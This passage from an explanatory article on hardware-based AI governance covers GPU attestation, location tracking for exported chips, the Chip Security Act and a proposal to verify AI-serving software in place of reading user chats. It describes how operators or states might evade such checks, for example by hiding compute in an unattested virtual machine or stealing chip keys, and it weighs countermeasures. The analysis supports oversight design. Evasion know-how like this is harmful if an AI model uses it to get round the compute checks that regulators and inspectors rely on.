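Customers install Fleet Intelligence on their servers, where it reports each GPU's temperature, power use and faults. It also has each GPU attest its firmware once a day. NVIDIA supports this attestation on its two newest generations of GPU but not on the generation before them, which includes the H100 and H200 that the smugglers were selling. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software estimates location partly from communication delays, though NVIDIA's own introduction does not describe this. According to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA stresses that the software only monitors GPUs and cannot switch them off. Smugglers can choose not to install it, so it helps only if NVIDIA or the government follows up on chips that never report.

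On 4 December 2026 the journalist Maggie Eastland reported that the Chip Security Act was about to be added to the annual defence bill. People who spoke anonymously about the negotiations said that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval it needed the day before. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has done every year for half a century, for the Act to become law. Eastland writes that the Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The department might therefore require only inventory monitoring, without attestation.

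### Checking the software instead of reading the chats

Governments that want to prevent the misuse of AI could require companies to monitor what people write to it. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) argues that attestation offers an alternative. Gloria Z wrote the essay on a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The essay is a personal view and not necessarily the institute's.

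Under this proposal, the regulator sets rules for the software that serves a model, such as requiring it to run every request through a safety filter and log how much computing power it uses. The hardware attests that exactly this software is running. An auditor reviews the software and checks the evidence without seeing anyone's messages. If the filter flags a message, a second protected model can decide what to do. Outsiders could use the same method to check that a government is not using AI to spy on people. Companies that offer private AI services already build most of the components because their customers want them.

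The filter still examines every message, even if no person reads it, and a government could demand a filter that looks for political dissent. If the company has to publish the software, people can at least see what the filter looks for, which they can't do when monitoring is secret.

A harder problem is to show that nothing else is running. An attestation report covers one protected virtual machine, and the operator can start a second one on the same server, with a different model and no filter. Gloria Z gives an example with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the operator hides 1% of that capacity, the hidden work comes to

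10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.01 = 10¹⁷ operations a second.

After 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, it reaches 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed.

Gloria Z suggests combining several checks. Inspectors can compare the declared work with the building's power use and network traffic, and rerun a random selection of the declared jobs. They can also have a GPU run a quick calculation with the weights it is supposed to have in memory. A GPU that has to fetch them first will respond too late. An operator would have to evade all of these imperfect checks at the same time, but Gloria Z does not consider the problem solved.

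### Control by vendors or by one state

Any such system gives power to whoever controls the chips. Schoen and Ross Anderson objected in 2003 that attestation would let software companies set rules for people's own PCs. Hardware governance needs the feature they criticised, because a rule on AI chips is useless if the owner can make the chips report something false.

The manufacturers would have considerable power, since their certificates are used to determine which evidence is genuine. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part to accept, because a treaty cannot rely only on companies based in one of the countries that sign it.

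States that buy chips also have reason to worry, especially if a foreign government can switch the chips off. Ansari calls this objection political, since better engineering would not remove it. Petrie and colleagues accept that other countries would see fully automatic enforcement on their chips as violating their sovereignty. Requiring approval from a majority of governments would spread the power, but nobody has designed this in detail. Ansari also warns that an authoritarian government could abuse control over computing power, and that large AI companies could use it to keep out competitors.

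The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, a Washington group that opposes the Chip Security Act, compares it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government project for encrypted phones that the authorities could unlock. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the chip's design, and only one commercial phone ever used it. The comparison fits remote off-switches better than location checks, because a stranger who gained control of an off-switch could shut down a data centre. In a location check, the chip sends a signed reply to a nonce, which reveals roughly where the chip is but does not give access to its data.

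Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, sees some of these mechanisms as a way to protect poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of them offer GPUs there. Many other countries depend on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Gomes argues that restricting these models would push users towards unsupervised channels, whereas hardware safeguards would let the models stay open. But the same few countries would design the hardware, so Gomes wants an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to oversee it. Older chips without the safeguards would also remain in use for years.

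### When the operator is a state

Most of the systems in this history assume that the operator is a company or a criminal. Under a treaty, the operator may be a state that owns the data centre, employs the guards, has laboratories that can take chips apart and has influence over a chip manufacturer. The physical security that Intel and AMD rely on offers no protection against a state that controls it.

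Ansari accepts that no chip can withstand such an attacker indefinitely, and proposes a lower standard. Companies and criminal groups should find cheating more expensive than compliance. A state should not be able to cheat without leaving traces that inspectors can find later, as with the IAEA's seals on nuclear material. Ansari also argues that a state can't tamper with thousands of chips one by one, and that a flaw planted during design or manufacture is more dangerous because it would affect every chip.

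This holds only if inspectors have a register of individual chips, so that a stolen key can authenticate only one machine. But in the example of the 10,000 GPUs, the hidden 1% is 100 chips, and a state might well manage to steal keys for that many. Higher thresholds make this harder, because reaching 10²⁵ operations in the same 116 days would take 1,000 chips.

Gloria Z's main recommendation is hardware that all sides can examine, starting with open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, two security chips whose plans are public. Some commercial products already use such designs. But an open design doesn't show that a factory followed it, and outsiders still have few ways to check what happens inside a chip factory.
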